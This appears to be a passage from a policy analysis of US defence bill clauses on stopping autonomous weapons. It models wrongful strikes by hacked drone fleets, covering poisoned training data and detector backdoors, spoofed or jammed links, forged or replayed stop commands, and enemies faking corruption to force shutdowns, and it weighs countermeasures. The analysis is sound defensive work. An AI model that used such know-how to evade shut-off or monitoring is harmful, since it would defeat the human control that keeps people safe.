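Here N is the number of systems affected, r is the number of wrongful engagements each one makes per hour, and t is the hours until someone shuts them off. The figures that follow are illustrative. If one system makes six wrongful engagements an hour and its operator stops it after ten minutes, it makes one wrongful engagement (1 × 6 × 1/6). If the same hack affects 200 systems, they make 200 wrongful engagements in the same ten minutes.

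The shut-off time has three parts: noticing the fault, deciding to act and getting the command to the weapons. A better switch shortens only the last. If staff need two hours to realise that the strikes are wrong, 200 systems with enough ammunition will make 2,400 wrongful engagements in that time. Section 1645 of the committee's bill would partly address the delay in noticing faults by requiring the Pentagon to appoint a senior official for attacks on AI and report how well it can monitor systems "in real time" for manipulation.

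### Limiting the damage in advance

Designers can limit each factor before anything goes wrong. The table applies four measures, one at a time, to the 200 systems.

| Measure | What it limits | Wrongful engagements if shut-off takes 10 minutes | If it takes 2 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 200 | 2,400 |
| Only 20 systems have the corrupted update | N | 20 | 240 |
| Four software versions, one of them corrupted | N | 50 | 600 |
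| Two munitions per system | r × t | 200 | 400 |
| Authority to attack expires after 15 minutes | t | 200 | 300 |

Staggering updates works well against a fault that appears quickly, since engineers can halt the rollout after the first bad strikes. It does little against a backdoor, because a patient enemy will wait until every system has the update before using the trigger. Staggering also delays urgent repairs, so if the update fixes a known weakness, the 180 systems still waiting for it remain exposed.

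A less obvious drawback of diverse software is that it makes losing some drones more likely. Suppose an enemy has a 10% chance of corrupting any one version, independently of the others. If all 200 drones run the same version, there is a 10% chance of losing all of them. If they are split into four groups of 50, each running a different version, the chance of losing at least one group rises to 34% (1 − 0.9⁴), but the chance of losing all four falls to one in 10,000. The average number of corrupted drones is 20 either way. Diversity therefore makes losses more frequent but usually smaller, which is a good trade if a commander can recover from losing 50 drones but not 200.

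This works only if the versions are independent. Four companies that train their detectors on the same poisoned dataset will produce four corrupted versions. Section 1652 of the committee's bill could help by requiring AI contractors to keep a list of the models and datasets behind each product and to deliver an updated copy within 48 hours of a request. Investigators who found a poisoned dataset could use these lists to find other weapons that depended on it, although 48 hours is a long time if those weapons are already in flight.

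Ammunition limits are the hardest safeguard for an enemy to defeat, because corrupted software cannot create more munitions. They make no difference in the ten-minute case, where each system attacks only once, but they cut the two-hour total by five-sixths. They also reduce the army's firepower against real targets. A drone that destroys itself in its attack already has a limit of one, so the number of possible attacks depends on how many drones the army launches.

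Expiring authority means a weapon may attack only for a set period unless a person renews its permission. Like the time limit in Directive 3000.09, it does not depend on anyone noticing the fault. But it needs a clock that the corrupted software cannot reset, and a clock set by satellite signals can be spoofed. Run-time monitors can enforce the deadline separately from the main software and also lower r by blocking attacks outside a permitted area.

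A defender of autonomous weapons could reply that the formula includes only disasters. Suppose people flying drones by hand cause one wrongful engagement in 100 flights, and autonomous drones cause one in 200. Autonomy then prevents one wrongful engagement every 200 flights, so it takes 40,000 flights to offset a hack that causes 200. If such hacks happen less than once every 40,000 flights, the autonomous force does less harm overall. The argument is sound if the numbers are right, but nobody can measure how often hacks will succeed in a future war, the way testers can measure everyday errors. A simple sum also treats 200 mistakes in ten minutes as no worse than 200 spread over years, although so many at once could start a war or break an alliance.

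### Manual control without a link

The Senate's clause would make manual control available in four situations, and it suits some of them better than others. It makes good sense for a drone with false satellite coordinates or a poisoned detector, because the drone may still have a working radio, so a pilot who notices the problem can steer it by camera.

Jamming is different because it cuts the link that a distant pilot needs to control a drone manually. A fibre-optic cable or a crew on board would solve the problem, but a cable is too short for many missions and a crew defeats the purpose of an uncrewed weapon. The qualifier about system design keeps the clause from requiring the impossible, but it also exempts a weapon from the requirement when that weapon is hardest to control.

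The drafters seem to have conflated fail-safe behaviour with manual control. A fail-safe weapon enters its least harmful state after losing control, but the clause defines the fail-safe as a return to manual control. A better clause would require manual control where a link exists and a specified safe state where it does not. Engineers would then have to choose a lost-link behaviour that includes no new attacks, and testers could check it. Another part of the committee's bill comes close to this by adopting the directive's limits on the time and area of an engagement.

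Manual control also does not scale. If ten operators supervise 200 drones and all 200 go wrong, the operators can fly only ten by hand. The other 190 need a command that stops them all at once. For a large force, the power to terminate attacks is therefore more valuable than the manual control the clause emphasises.

People who rarely fly or identify targets by hand may also do it badly. Both bills would require regular tests of operators' skill in identifying targets, assessing threats and engaging without automation. Section 1649 of the committee's bill would have the Pentagon compare how fast these skills fade in people who use AI and in people who do the same tasks without it, and study how long the skills take to recover. The findings from tracking people over time would be due three years after the act became law, and the Pentagon would field many more autonomous weapons before then.

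Practice may not be enough for missile defence crews, because they may have only seconds to act. Both bills reasonably make exceptions for weapons that intercept incoming threats under human supervision, but the clause will help those crews least if an enemy spoofs the radar.

### The shut-off command as a target

A command that can stop 200 weapons at once is an attractive target for an enemy, who could forge it to disarm the force in the middle of a battle or block it to keep a corrupted force attacking. If every weapon accepts the same secret code, one theft compromises them all, and the safety device creates a new shared flaw of the kind Scharre warned about.

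Separate codes for each unit limit what a thief can do. Each command also needs a number or time stamp that makes it valid only once, or an enemy could record a genuine stop order and resend it the next day. The weapon should accept an order to stop more readily than an order to resume, because resuming a corrupted attack is usually a worse mistake than stopping a sound one. The command must also reach a part of the weapon that the main software cannot override, since a hijacker who controls that software would make it ignore the command.

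Designers can also require several officers to agree. Suppose three officers hold separate codes, each has an 80% chance of getting a command through, and an enemy has a 1% chance of having stolen each code. If these chances are independent, the choice looks like this:

| Codes needed to stop the weapons | Chance that a genuine stop order works | Chance that an enemy can forge one |
|---|---|---|
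| Any one of three | 99.2% | 3.0% |
| Any two of three | 89.6% | 0.03% |
| All three | 51.2% | 0.0001% |

Requiring two codes cuts the risk of forgery by a factor of about 100 but makes roughly one in ten genuine orders fail. Nuclear weapons require agreement before use, and their designers accept that some genuine orders will fail because an unwanted detonation is much worse than a delay. Delay is the danger with a shut-off, so it may be wiser to let any one officer stop the weapons. Jamming would probably hit all three officers' links together. If the links always failed together, a genuine order would work 80% of the time however many codes it needed, so extra officers would not help against jamming.

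The House bill included a pilot programme for stronger ways to verify that a human had authorised "consequential actions". Such technology could help prove that a shut-off order was genuine. The House had put the programme in the part of its bill that covers research. That part of the negotiated bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), no longer lists the programme, so the negotiators either moved it or dropped it.

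### Disarming a force by making it safe

An enemy may be able to trigger a fail-safe without forging a shut-off command. If a drone breaks off its attack whenever it loses its link, a jammer can stop it. If commanders shut down a whole fleet at the first sign of corruption, the enemy can fake the signs, perhaps by corrupting one drone and making the result obvious.

Whether to shut down depends on how likely the corruption is and what each mistake would cost. Let p be the chance that the fleet really is corrupted, W the harm it would do if it were, and L the loss from stopping a sound fleet. Stopping is the better choice when:

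p × W > (1 − p) × L, or p > L / (W + L)

If a corrupted fleet would kill 200 people and stopping a sound one would lead to 20 deaths, the commander should stop the fleet whenever the chance of corruption exceeds about 9%. That threshold is low, and an enemy could create that much doubt fairly easily. If the fleet is all that protects a town from incoming missiles, stopping a sound fleet may lead to as many deaths as letting a corrupted one run, which would raise the threshold to 50%.

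Commanders can make the trick less rewarding. They can stop one software version and keep the others flying, which is another benefit of diversity. They can let a suspect system defend itself against missiles and drones but not attack vehicles or people. They can also keep some crewed or cable-controlled weapons in reserve, so that a shutdown leaves the force weaker but not helpless. These measures cost money, and an army that has replaced most of its pilots and gunners with autonomous systems will have fewer options.

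The risk of being disarmed is a good reason to choose the safe state carefully for each mission, but a weaker reason to build weapons without a shut-off. An enemy would gain much more from hijacking a force that has no shut-off than from grounding one that does.

### Earlier principles on shut-off and responsibility

The United States had already made a similar promise internationally in the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which it launched in February 2023 and revised that November. Governments that endorse it agree to adopt safeguards against failures, including the ability to detect unintended consequences and to respond, for example by "disengaging or deactivating deployed systems". More than 50 governments had endorsed the declaration by the end of 2024, but Russia and China had not.

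The declaration is less demanding than the Senate's clause. It does not require manual control under jamming, so a weapon that detects a fault and switches itself off could comply. That makes the declaration more realistic for long-range drones, but it is not legally binding and has no inspectors. The Senate's text would bind only the United States, but its reviews and reports would let Congress check whether the Pentagon was complying.

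CNAS published *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* in 2021. Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary, wrote them to guide how armed forces use such weapons under the law of war. The principles emphasise human responsibility, so that a commander cannot blame a machine for an unlawful attack. Section 1653 of the committee's bill takes a similar approach. It would require an "identifiable human chain of command and control" for every use of force, and reviews after each action that can identify who made the decisions.

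Responsibility of this kind gives commanders a strong reason not to launch weapons that they cannot stop. It works less well against hidden corruption. A commander who launches a drone with a poisoned detector may have followed every rule and had no way to know about the flaw. The people who could have found it, such as the supplier who bought the images or the official who approved the update, may be outside the chain of command.
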